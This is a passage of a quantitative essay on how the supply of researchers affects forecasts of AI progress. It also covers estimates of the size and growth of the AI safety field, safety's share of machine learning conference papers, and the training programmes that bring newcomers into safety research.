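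Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, each of them can use more compute, so Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as well. Accounting for that expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both researcher speed and research compute doubles algorithmic progress, while doubling researcher speed alone raises it by only 46%.

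The effect of hiring is similarly hard to isolate because staff, compute and AI assistance have all grown together at the leading labs. Any estimate of how much new researchers contribute therefore depends on the exponents the forecaster chose. These growth rates alone can't show whether a lab's hires drove its progress or merely arrived as its compute grew.

### Limits on working in parallel

Jones's equation does not limit how many people can usefully work at once. If L rose a millionfold tomorrow, A would rise sharply almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible even with an unlimited number of excellent researchers, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

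A small exponent λ only reduces the problem, because it slows progress without capping it. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which research effort and the current quality of the algorithms are complements, so what researchers already know limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data.

This objection matters little for ordinary changes in the supply of people, because a 15% fall in doctoral entry or a lab doubling its staff is not far outside the range the data cover. The missing ceiling matters much more in forecasts where AI systems add the equivalent of millions of researchers within a few years.

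### Whose researchers count

L in these estimates usually counts only one company's staff, but OpenAI also uses ideas published elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. Computer vision researchers developed them, and they are now standard in language models. Omitting outside researchers makes a lab's own research look more productive than it is. It also distorts the growth rate of the inputs, because universities have probably added researchers and compute more slowly than labs have.

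If the relevant researchers are those of the whole field, their number might grow by 0.2 a year, or 22%, instead of 0.85. With compute still growing at 1.3, research effort would grow at 0.94 a year, and λ/β would have to rise from 0.96 to 1.17 to explain the same algorithmic progress. Researchers would then supply only 7% of the progress, because their number grows much more slowly than compute, but each additional researcher would add more progress than under the earlier assumption. The 22% is invented, but the true figure must be well below the growth of the labs, which expand largely by hiring from the rest of the field.

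However, Ho and Whitfill argue that ideas from outside the leading companies may matter less than they seem to, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of frontier models until a company with enough compute tries them.

Counting papers is one way to include researchers outside the labs, and unlike a headcount, it gives more weight to productive researchers. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling by the number of papers in each field. Their central estimates of λ/β were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were very wide.

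Counting papers is still a poor substitute for counting researchers. Much of the work of building a model, such as running large training jobs, never becomes a paper. A count of language papers would also miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, just as OpenAI's staff list does. To measure progress, Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of algorithmic progress for each field. With so little data, some of their estimates of λ alone came out above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. They trust only the ratio λ/β.

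Better answers would need experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms, which would directly measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of compute. The hardest part would be testing whether the improvements still work at full scale, because very few organisations can afford a full-scale training run.

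## What a shortfall of researchers would change: a worked example

In 2025 the number of new computer science doctoral students fell 15% in the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks. At the median pace, that class will finish around 2031. This example assumes that every later class is just as small. The table shows how the shortage would spread from the universities to a frontier lab's hiring, then its staff and finally its algorithms.

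| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in new doctoral students | 15% | counted, in 63 departments |
| Year the shortage reaches employers | about 2031 | median time for 2024 graduates, assumed to hold |
| New doctorates as a share of the lab's hires | 42% | assumed, from the share of doctorate holders among people already in the field |
| Fall in the lab's hires | 6.3% | calculated |
| Staff growth without the shortage | 60% a year | assumed, near OpenAI's average since 2016 |
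| Staff growth with the shortage | 56% a year | calculated |
| Weight of researchers in research effort | 0.33 | estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget |
| Growth of compute | 3.7-fold a year | estimated from OpenAI's spending |
| Fall in the speed of algorithmic progress | 0.8% | calculated |

If 42% of hires are new doctorates and the lab finds 15% fewer of them, it hires 6.3% fewer people (0.42 × 0.15). A lab of 1,000 that would have added 600 people in a year adds 562. In natural logarithms, its staff grows by 0.446 a year instead of 0.470. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, research effort grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.470 = 1.026 a year without the shortage and 1.018 with it, which is 0.8% slower. In the steady state, algorithmic progress slows by the same 0.8%. After five years, the lab's algorithms would be about two weeks behind where they would have been without the shortage.

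Most of the assumptions exaggerate the effect. A lab can recruit people with doctorates from other countries, outbid other employers for the graduates who remain, or hire people with master's degrees instead. The 42% may also be too high for new hires. SignalFire's *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools*, which uses the investment firm's own data, reports that the share of AI hires with doctorates or from top universities has fallen significantly since peaking in 2015.

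Other assumptions raise the slowdown slightly. If 10% of the staff leave each year, the lab must hire 700 people to grow by 600, and the slowdown is 0.9%. If staff grow 2.3-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, it is 1.0%. Even if every hire were a new doctoral graduate, it would be only 1.9%.

### Larger shocks

The next table compares the doctoral shortage with larger shocks, calculated from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. Halving a growth rate here means halving its logarithm, so staff grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, or compute grows 1.9-fold instead of 3.7-fold. The last column shows how far the lab's effective compute would be behind its old trend after five years.

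| Shock | Slowdown in algorithmic progress | Slowdown in growth of effective compute | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer new doctoral students (staff growing 1.6-fold) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 6 days |
| Staff growth halves | 12% | 6% | 3 months |
| Staff growth stops | 24% | 11% | 7 months |
| Compute growth halves | 38% | 44% | 27 months |

Halving compute growth slows AI progress about four times as much as ending staff growth, because compute contributes to both experiments and training. Epoch AI recently estimated that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, which supports the compute figure. A compute slowdown is also realistic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects one under which AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests.

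In this model, closing every doctoral programme would cut hires by 42%, so the example lab would grow by 35% a year instead of 60%, but algorithmic progress would slow by only about 5.5%. The model probably leaves something out if ending doctoral education has so little effect.

A mistake in counting today's researchers can change a forecast more than a shortage of new ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute. One condition is that the efficiency of AI systems has grown faster than the research input behind it. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and uses lab staff growth, 0.86 a year, as the growth in research input. The ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

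But lab staff include salespeople, so research staff may be growing more slowly than the total. If they grew only 1.6-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.47, the ratio would be about 2, and sustained acceleration would look much more likely. At 1.15, the top of Tadepalli's range for staff growth, the ratio would be 0.8 and the acceleration would fade. Efficiency growth is even less certain. Tadepalli estimates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, compared with 11% for staff growth.

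### A doctorate lasts longer than many forecasts

Students who started in 2025 will graduate around 2031. That is about three years after mid-2028, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, and he now expects one sooner. METR's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, about a year after the 2025 class graduates. Most students who start in 2027 would finish after that date.

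The METR note gives the number of people on each task AI can't yet do as L/(1−f), where L is the number of staff and f is the automation fraction. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect as a fivefold increase in staff. The doctoral shortage leaves the example lab with 2.4% fewer people after one year, and raising f from 0.5 to 0.512 would offset this loss.

The automation fraction would rise from 50% to 90% in less time than a doctorate takes. At the growth rates that the METR note gives for early 2026, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, and the rise would take 1.3 to 3.6 years, depending on how quickly better models take over tasks. Tadepalli's calibration implies less than eight months. It assumes that AI automates about 60% of the remaining work each time the length of task it can finish doubles, which has happened every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's estimate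 is based on well-defined software and research tasks, so it probably overstates how quickly AI takes over an ordinary researcher's job.

The METR note also assumes that staff grow by only 10% a year after 2029. In that case, the shortage of doctorates would reduce staff growth from 10% to 9.4% in 2031, a smaller change than in the example.

### If researchers and compute are complements

The calculation so far uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which keeps the weight of researchers at 0.33 however much compute a lab buys. If researchers and compute are complements, that weight rises as compute grows faster than staff.

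Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Suppose the same value applies to researchers and experiment compute, and researchers had a weight of 0.33 in 2025. Suppose also that compute grows 3.7-fold a year and staff grow 1.6-fold a year. Researchers' weight would then reach about 0.92 by 2031, and the doctoral shortage would slow algorithmic progress by about 4% instead of 0.8%.

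However, the same assumptions imply that algorithmic progress would be almost 50% slower by 2031 even without a shortage of doctorates, because staff couldn't keep up with compute. Anthropic shows no sign of such a slowdown. METR found that it was progressing faster than its historical rate, though AI assistance could be hiding a growing shortage of people.

Complementarity strengthens the case for adding researchers only if researchers are the scarcer input. In Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, large experiments are scarce, so extra researchers would add little. But Whitfill and Wu also point out that researchers can make up for some missing compute by designing experiments more carefully and testing ideas at small scale first.

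Research output still depends on the number of people as long as some tasks need them. In Tadepalli's model, if compute for running AI systems were unlimited, research output would still have a ceiling of L × (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity between tasks. When σ is 0, this is the METR formula. When σ is 0.61, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling 62-fold, compared with fivefold when σ is 0. At either value of σ, losing 2.4% of the staff lowers the ceiling by 2.4%. That percentage stays the same as automation advances, but the loss becomes small compared with the gain from automation.

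### A few exceptional researchers

Models that add up researchers assume that enough ordinary ones can replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Whitfill and Wu list the same assumption as a limitation of their estimates. Fortune (2026) reports that a relatively small group of people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, and that their work can determine how quickly a lab's models improve.

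There is some evidence that algorithmic progress has been concentrated in a few innovations by small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in its 2022 Chinchilla paper. Eight people wrote the original transformer paper and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper.

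The 30 people didn't necessarily produce most of the progress. Both papers built on earlier work, and many researchers pursued ideas that failed, so nobody could have picked the successful 30 in advance. Both innovations become more valuable as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that growing compute may explain much of what other studies measure as steady progress from new ideas.

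Pay is another sign of concentration. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. After adjusting for inflation, earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while top academic earnings rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Companies evidently value a few people very highly, though part of that value comes from the compute those people direct. The weight of 0.33 already allows for some of this because Ho and Whitfill derived it from spending, so a researcher who costs $2 million counts as much as ten who cost $200,000 each.

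Citation counts are a weaker guide. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of 17,942 machine learning papers, found that authors' positions in their collaboration network strongly affect how often others cite them, even after controlling for what the papers are about. Citation rankings therefore partly measure connections and may make talent look more concentrated than it is.

If exceptional researchers matter most, a shortage of students doesn't necessarily do more damage on average. If one doctoral student in a thousand becomes exceptional, a class of 1,700 contains 1.7 of them on average and a class of 1,446 contains 1.45, which is the same 15% fall as in class size. But with numbers this small, chance would affect the count in any one year more than class size would.

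The effect depends more on which students are missing. If universities shrank their classes by turning away the weakest applicants, almost all of the future stars would still enter. If visa problems kept out the strongest foreign applicants, who can easily study elsewhere, the United States would lose more than 15% of the future stars, though many of them would still do research in other countries.

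A few people could dominate progress only if ability were very unevenly distributed. In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is worth about four median researchers, so the top 0.1% supply only about 0.4% of the total. For the top 1% to supply half, each would have to be worth 99 ordinary researchers. The two innovations and the pay data suggest that ability is more unevenly distributed than in the model, but nobody has measured by how much.

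### Ideas from universities

The example also leaves out the research that doctoral students do while they train. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI research, came from Geoffrey Hinton's lab at the University of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students. Akcigit and colleagues recount that all three moved to Google in 2013 when it bought their startup.

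Universities still produce a large share of published research. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked worked in industry, but industry accounted for 32% of AI papers. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards and took out many more patents. So when a lab hires a professor, other labs lose much of what that person would have published.

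Smaller classes affect university research well before 2031. One class that is 15% smaller has little effect on the total number of doctoral students, but after five or six such classes the total would be about 15% smaller. If university research has a weight of 0.3 in the algorithms that labs use, and shrinks in proportion to the number of doctoral students, labs' algorithms would fall about two more weeks behind. The 0.3 is invented, and it could easily be too high for recent years, since the transformer and the Chinchilla result both came from companies.

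### When doctorates would decide the forecast

The supply of new PhDs could be the main factor in a forecast only if AI systems stopped taking over research tasks. If the share of tasks they automate stayed at 50%, the number of people on each remaining task would grow only as fast as the staff did, and a lab short of people could get more done only by hiring.

Researchers would also have to be the scarce input, with compute unable to replace them. Algorithmic progress would then be proportional to staff growth. For the example lab, which grows 60% a year, the doctoral shortage would slow progress by about 5%, or by 12% if the lab could hire only new doctoral graduates.

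A shortfall has a larger effect when a lab's staff grows slowly. A lab that hires 20 people and loses 10 each year for every 100 it employs grows by 10%. If all its hires are new doctoral graduates and it finds 15% fewer of them, it grows by only 7%. Its algorithmic progress would then slow by about 30%, and after five years its algorithms would be 17 months behind where they would otherwise have been. Growth this slow is plausible, since the METR note assumes 10% a year after 2029. The size of the effect therefore depends most on what is assumed about automation.

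METR's note says AI progress could "hit a wall" if the growth of compute and human labour slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and labs ran out of useful new ways to spend money. A shortage of researchers could therefore help cause the stall in automation that would make researchers scarce. But the small class of 2025 will graduate too late to cause a shortage in 2030. Visa refusals, retirements and a slowdown in retraining could reduce the number of researchers before then.

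## How many people work on AI safety, and whether the field keeps pace

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides the most detailed recent headcount of the field. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) do technical safety research, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, and about 500 do non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years. Because the field is so small, a few hundred researchers could be half of its technical workforce, although the same number would barely change a forecast of AI capabilities.

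### How McAleese counted

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to compile separate lists of about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and made what the post calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs.

The British government's AI Security Institute is the largest technical entry, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, for a total of 85 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 14%. University groups have about 130.

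McAleese counted lab teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, estimating their size partly from their research output. The count excludes engineers who spend only part of their week on safety, and McAleese acknowledges that including them could raise the labs' totals significantly.

### One list, several growth rates

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. The yearly figures assume that every organisation has had its present size since it began. Google DeepMind started in 2010, for example, so the series includes 30 safety researchers there in every year since then. A reader who knew the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on extreme risks from AI that year, whereas the series has more than 50. McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high.

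Overstating headcounts in the early years makes growth look too slow. In an earlier version of the analysis, McAleese assumed that each organisation starts with one person and adds staff at a steady rate. This undercounts the early staff of organisations that grow quickly and then level off, which makes growth look too fast. The table shows the results of applying both assumptions to the 2025 list, alongside the counts McAleese made at the time.

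| Method | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, every organisation always at its present size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical, curve fitted to 2010–2025 | – | – | 21% |
| Technical, separate counts made in 2022 and 2025 | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical, every organisation growing steadily from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |
| Technical and non-technical, separate counts | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

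The same list of organisations can therefore give a growth rate of 16% or 56% a year. The count made in 2022 is roughly midway between the two reconstructions for that year, which is some reason to prefer the 26% figure.

The two counts cover different groups of people. The 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees who did not belong to a listed organisation, while the 2025 list includes almost none. Without them, technical staff grew from about 220 to 604, or 40% a year. But McAleese searched more widely in 2025, and any existing organisation that the 2022 list missed makes growth look too fast.

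The wider search most affects the count of non-technical work, which rose fivefold. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, but the 2022 count for the whole non-technical field was 100. The count for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from about four FTEs to 25. A researcher there said perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced AI, and McAleese offered to lower the centre's count.

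Some of the growth is real. The European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, did not exist in 2022, and neither did the government institutes in Britain and the United States. New organisations account for 195 non-technical FTEs. If the older organisations had not grown, non-technical staff would still have risen from 100 to 295, and the total number of safety staff would have grown by about 31% a year instead of 40%.

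Technical organisations on the list that began in 2023 have 136 FTEs, those from 2024 have 83, and those from 2025 have 24. The method would produce a drop even without a slowdown, because new organisations have had little time to grow and outsiders are less likely to know about them. McAleese also pointed out that 2025 was not over when the post appeared in September.

### People the list misses

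Several readers thought that 1,100 was too low. One argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and had missed academics who do the same work without the label. McAleese agreed. That reader, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, counted about 18 technical FTEs there, compared with 10 FTEs on the list.

Another reader argued that the 2025 edition must still be missing people, perhaps enough to raise the total by 50% to 100%, because each new edition adds people who had already been working on safety for years. In 2022 McAleese had put the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people, and by 2025 the figure for 2016 had risen above 100. McAleese replied that the new list had more organisations and that the assumption about their growth had changed. The changed assumption is enough to explain the revision.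 Under the 2022 assumption, the 2025 list would give only about 34 FTEs for 2016, which is no higher than the old estimate. The upward revisions are therefore weak evidence of an undercount.

Staff counts at the labs are better evidence. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared the investment in safety staff to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, so safety staff are 3.4% of the total.

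Olson's count of 373 people includes about 200 at OpenAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had counted 25 FTEs there, 15 technical and 10 non-technical. Hiring can't plausibly explain an eightfold difference in half a year, so most of it must come from how each count defined safety work. Mentat notes that Olson doesn't define safety. People who block abusive users or write acceptable-use rules could be in Olson's figure but not in McAleese's.

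The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a larger total. Its guide *Loss of control*, updated in 2026, estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, including some unrelated to losing control of AI systems. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, is confident that thousands of people work on misaligned AI, not tens of thousands. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, but they had not come out when he wrote.

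The organisation's earlier figures do not give a clear growth rate either. *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2023) put the number at 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, plus about 800 people in complementary roles. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the field grew over three and a half years by about 78% a year from 400, or by about 30% a year from the 1,200 that includes complementary roles. The 2026 figure probably includes some of those roles, so the lower rate is likely to be more accurate.

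As of spring 2026, there was no reliable estimate of how many people worked on AI safety that year. Training programmes expected more than 2,000 people to finish in 2026, several times the technical workforce McAleese counted, but many of those people already worked in the field or would not stay in it.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Counting papers avoids having to decide which organisations belong to the field. A 2026 study classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

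| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers has risen about 25-fold since 2019, but its growth has slowed. The share grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so the number of papers will rise. The share should change less, because it is similar at all three conferences.

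Random errors can't explain the trend, although a language model that reads only abstracts will make some. In 2019 the model found nine safety papers among 2,701, so it can't have wrongly labelled more than 0.33% of that year's papers as safety research. At the same error rate, at most 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026 would be mislabelled. But the error rate may have risen because safety has become fashionable. If authors now mention safety in abstracts that would not have mentioned it in 2019, the share of safety papers rises without any change in the research. Some of the extra papers reflect the spread of AI writing tools, which have raised the output of the whole field.

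The definition covers a wide range of work. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness, which protects models from inputs designed to fool them (298), and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four topics make up 73% of the papers, and all of them can also improve commercial products.

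Work aimed specifically at dangerous AI systems is much rarer, at 156 papers, or 7% of the safety total: 55 test for dangerous abilities, 53 deal with monitoring, 34 study scheming and deception, nine concern AI control (preventing harm from a model even if the model is trying to cause it), and five concern models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Conference counts may understate this work, since many safety researchers publish preprints, reports and blog posts instead.

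The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, uses a still wider definition of safety research, which includes any work meant to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal side effects. A method that helps a self-driving car see in fog would probably qualify, but it would be more likely to fall under reliability research in the conference classification.

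Some of the growth has happened outside the organisations on McAleese's list. The group that classified the papers searched the full texts for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose texts the group could retrieve had one, or 16%. The group describes this as a slight fall, but it looks steep even without relying on the tiny 2019 sample, because about a third of all the papers from 2019 to 2025 had such a link.

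The true share is probably somewhat higher than 16%, because the group estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, and a fixed list of organisations tends to leave out the newest ones. Even so, the number of papers without a link rose from four in 2019 to about 800 in 2026. Most of the new safety papers come from people whom a count of safety organisations would miss.

### A rough total for 2026

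If each accepted paper takes one person-year of work, including the time of all its co-authors, the 800 papers from outside the safety organisations represent about 800 FTEs. This is a rough estimate of how many people McAleese missed.

| Step | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| McAleese's list | 604 |
| Replace the 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Olson's 373 | +288 |
| People behind papers with no link to a safety organisation | +800 |
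| University groups that are already on the list | −130 |
| Total | about 1,560 |

Including 500 non-technical FTEs, the whole field would have about 2,000 people, roughly consistent with 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand". One person-year per paper is a guess, and Olson's figure probably includes some non-technical staff. Counting rejected papers and papers for NeurIPS 2026 would raise the total.

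The list also has few Chinese groups. The only obvious one among the technical organisations is a Peking University team with 10 FTEs, less than 2% of the total. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 12% of AI safety articles had Chinese authors, which may be an undercount because it leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. If Chinese researchers made up 12% of the technical field, McAleese's total of 604 would rise to about 675, a much smaller correction than the ones for labs and universities.

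### Safety and capabilities side by side

Measuring whether safety keeps pace requires a capabilities figure for the same years and the same kind of work. Only the conference papers come close to providing one.

| Measure | Safety | Capabilities or the rest of the field | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical headcount, 2022 to 2025 | 300 to 600 (26% a year) | no matching count | unknown |
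| Staff at four labs, March 2026 | 373 | about 10,600, including sales and support | 3.4% |
| Conference papers, 2022 to 2025 | 48 to 744 (149% a year) | 4,950 to 11,505 (32% a year), including fairness and reliability | 1.0% to 6.1% |
| Job advertisements, March 2026 | mixed with other research | research is 12% of roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI | probably below 12% and 7% |
| Spending | grants of hundreds of millions of dollars a year | $12.1 billion at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 | unknown |

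The job advertisements come from the Epoch AI analysis by Denain and Hutcheson, which sorts roles by function. Jobs on alignment teams and jobs making models more capable can both be research roles, so this sorting shows how fast a lab's research is growing but not what the research is for.

The figures in the spending row aren't directly comparable. The grants come from philanthropic foundations, with most of the money from one, and pay for policy work and training as well as research. Anthropic's figure is its total spending on computing and staff, including safety teams and the cost of serving customers. A proper comparison would need the labs' own safety budgets.

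*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to compare the labs by using Google's Gemini model to sort their publications into safety and other work. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed some of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate website, and that labs keep most of their work on language model capabilities secret. A lab with 50 safety researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, each writing one paper a year, might publish all of the safety papers but only a tenth of the others. Half of its published papers would then be about safety, although safety researchers would be only 9% of its research staff. The same bias raises safety's share of the conference papers, because industry research on capabilities has become more secretive since 2022.

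### A rising share and a widening gap

Safety's share of papers in the conference data rose from 1.0% to 6.1% between 2022 and 2025, while the gap between the number of other papers and the number of safety papers grew from 4,902 to 10,761. Safety papers grew much faster in percentage terms, but from such a low base that the rest of the field still added far more papers each year.

The gap shrinks only when safety adds more people or papers a year than the rest of the field does. If there are *k* capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the safety field must grow *k* times as fast in percentage terms to keep the gap from widening. The four labs Olson counted have about 28 other employees for each safety employee. If the others grew by 25% in a year, safety staff would have to grow about eightfold in the same year.

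If safety staff grew 40% a year and other staff 25%, safety's share of staff would rise from 3.4% to 5.8% in five years, but the gap between the two groups would triple from about 10,300 people to 30,400. The field could therefore be described as catching up, based on its share, or as falling behind, based on the gap.

The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is usually a better measure for a forecast than the absolute gap between them, since long-run progress in Ho and Whitfill's model depends only on growth rates. The gap matters more if capabilities researchers create problems that safety researchers must solve one at a time, as when every new product needs its own safety tests.

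### Falling behind or catching up

The argument that safety is falling behind rests mainly on the frontier labs. If a lab's research staff grow 1.6-fold a year and technical safety researchers grow by 26%, the number of safety researchers per lab researcher halves in about three years. If lab staff instead grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's total staff did, it would halve in about 14 months, although OpenAI's total includes many salespeople. A reader of McAleese's post estimated from lab staff and the number of machine learning papers that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, also faster than technical safety. The labs have the most capable models and the most compute, so their ratio may matter more than the field-wide ratio.

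People who argue that safety is catching up count researchers across the whole field, because most of the researchers labs hire already did AI research elsewhere. If the number of capabilities researchers worldwide grew by only 22% a year, the invented figure from the earlier discussion of forecasting models, technical safety would be growing faster even at 26%. Conference papers show that safety research has spread far beyond the organisations that began it, so a headcount of those organisations leaves out most of the new authors.

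Much of the disagreement would disappear if the labs published each year how many of their researchers work on safety, using a consistent definition. On current evidence, safety makes up a growing share of published research but probably a shrinking share of researchers at the frontier labs. The trend at the labs is less certain, because Olson's count covers a single date and McAleese's much lower figures use a different definition.

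People also disagree about whether safety needs to keep pace. In the discussion of the post, McAleese compared the field with other large technical projects, using figures from a ChatGPT web search. About 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and about 3,000 on the Human Genome Project. This suggested to McAleese that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. If making AI safe is a problem like that, the field may already be close to the right size, and the number of capabilities researchers doesn't matter.

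A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, and that the field could already use its resources faster. The comparison with the human genome also only works if the target is fixed. Geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was, and its length stayed the same while they worked. AI systems become more capable every few months, and a safety method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. If so, safety research has to keep up with how fast the models improve.

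Compute may matter more than the number of people for whether safety research keeps pace. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, 26% more safety researchers a year (a doubling every three years) adds only about 0.08 to the yearly growth of research effort, measured in natural logarithms, while OpenAI's growth in compute adds 0.87. If safety teams' compute grew as fast as the rest of the lab's, their research effort would grow at 0.95 a year, against 1.15 for the lab as a whole, so the slower hiring would do limited harm. If their compute grew by only 50% a year, their research effort would grow at about 0.35, and safety research could fall far behind because researchers couldn't run enough experiments.

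## How safety researchers are trained, and where the route narrows

A newcomer can move into AI safety research in two years or less, whereas an American doctorate in computer science takes a median of 5.7 years. The usual route has four steps: an introductory course, a skills course, a mentored research fellowship and a job. BlueDot Impact runs online introductory courses, and ARENA, a programme in London, teaches technical skills. In a fellowship, an experienced researcher supervises the newcomer's project. SPAR's fellowship is part-time and remote, while those run by MATS and Anthropic are full-time. Many people skip or repeat steps. The table uses the programmes' own figures.

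| Programme | Length | Size | What graduates do |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours per course | over 10,000 alumni | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 27 people in summer 2026 | 6 of 26 had a safety job at the end, all arranged before the course |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | over 130 projects in spring 2026 | no figure |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often followed by 6 to 12 months more | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
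| Anthropic | 4 months | over 200 fellows since early 2025 | over 35% joined Anthropic |

### From a free course to a job

Most BlueDot Impact students begin with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course that takes five days or five weeks. In each of its five units, they read and write for three hours and discuss the material online for two hours in groups of about eight. Each group needs a facilitator but not a research supervisor, so the course can expand cheaply.

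BlueDot's 25% placement figure is hard to interpret. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, yet in an October 2026 interview with Dewi Erwan, BlueDot Impact put the total number of people working full-time to make AI go well at only two to three thousand. Either the 25% describes recent classes or "impactful roles" covers much more than safety research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a lower share, reporting that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, or about 14%, now have full-time safety jobs. Some would have found those jobs anyway. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of the 1,000 only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers.

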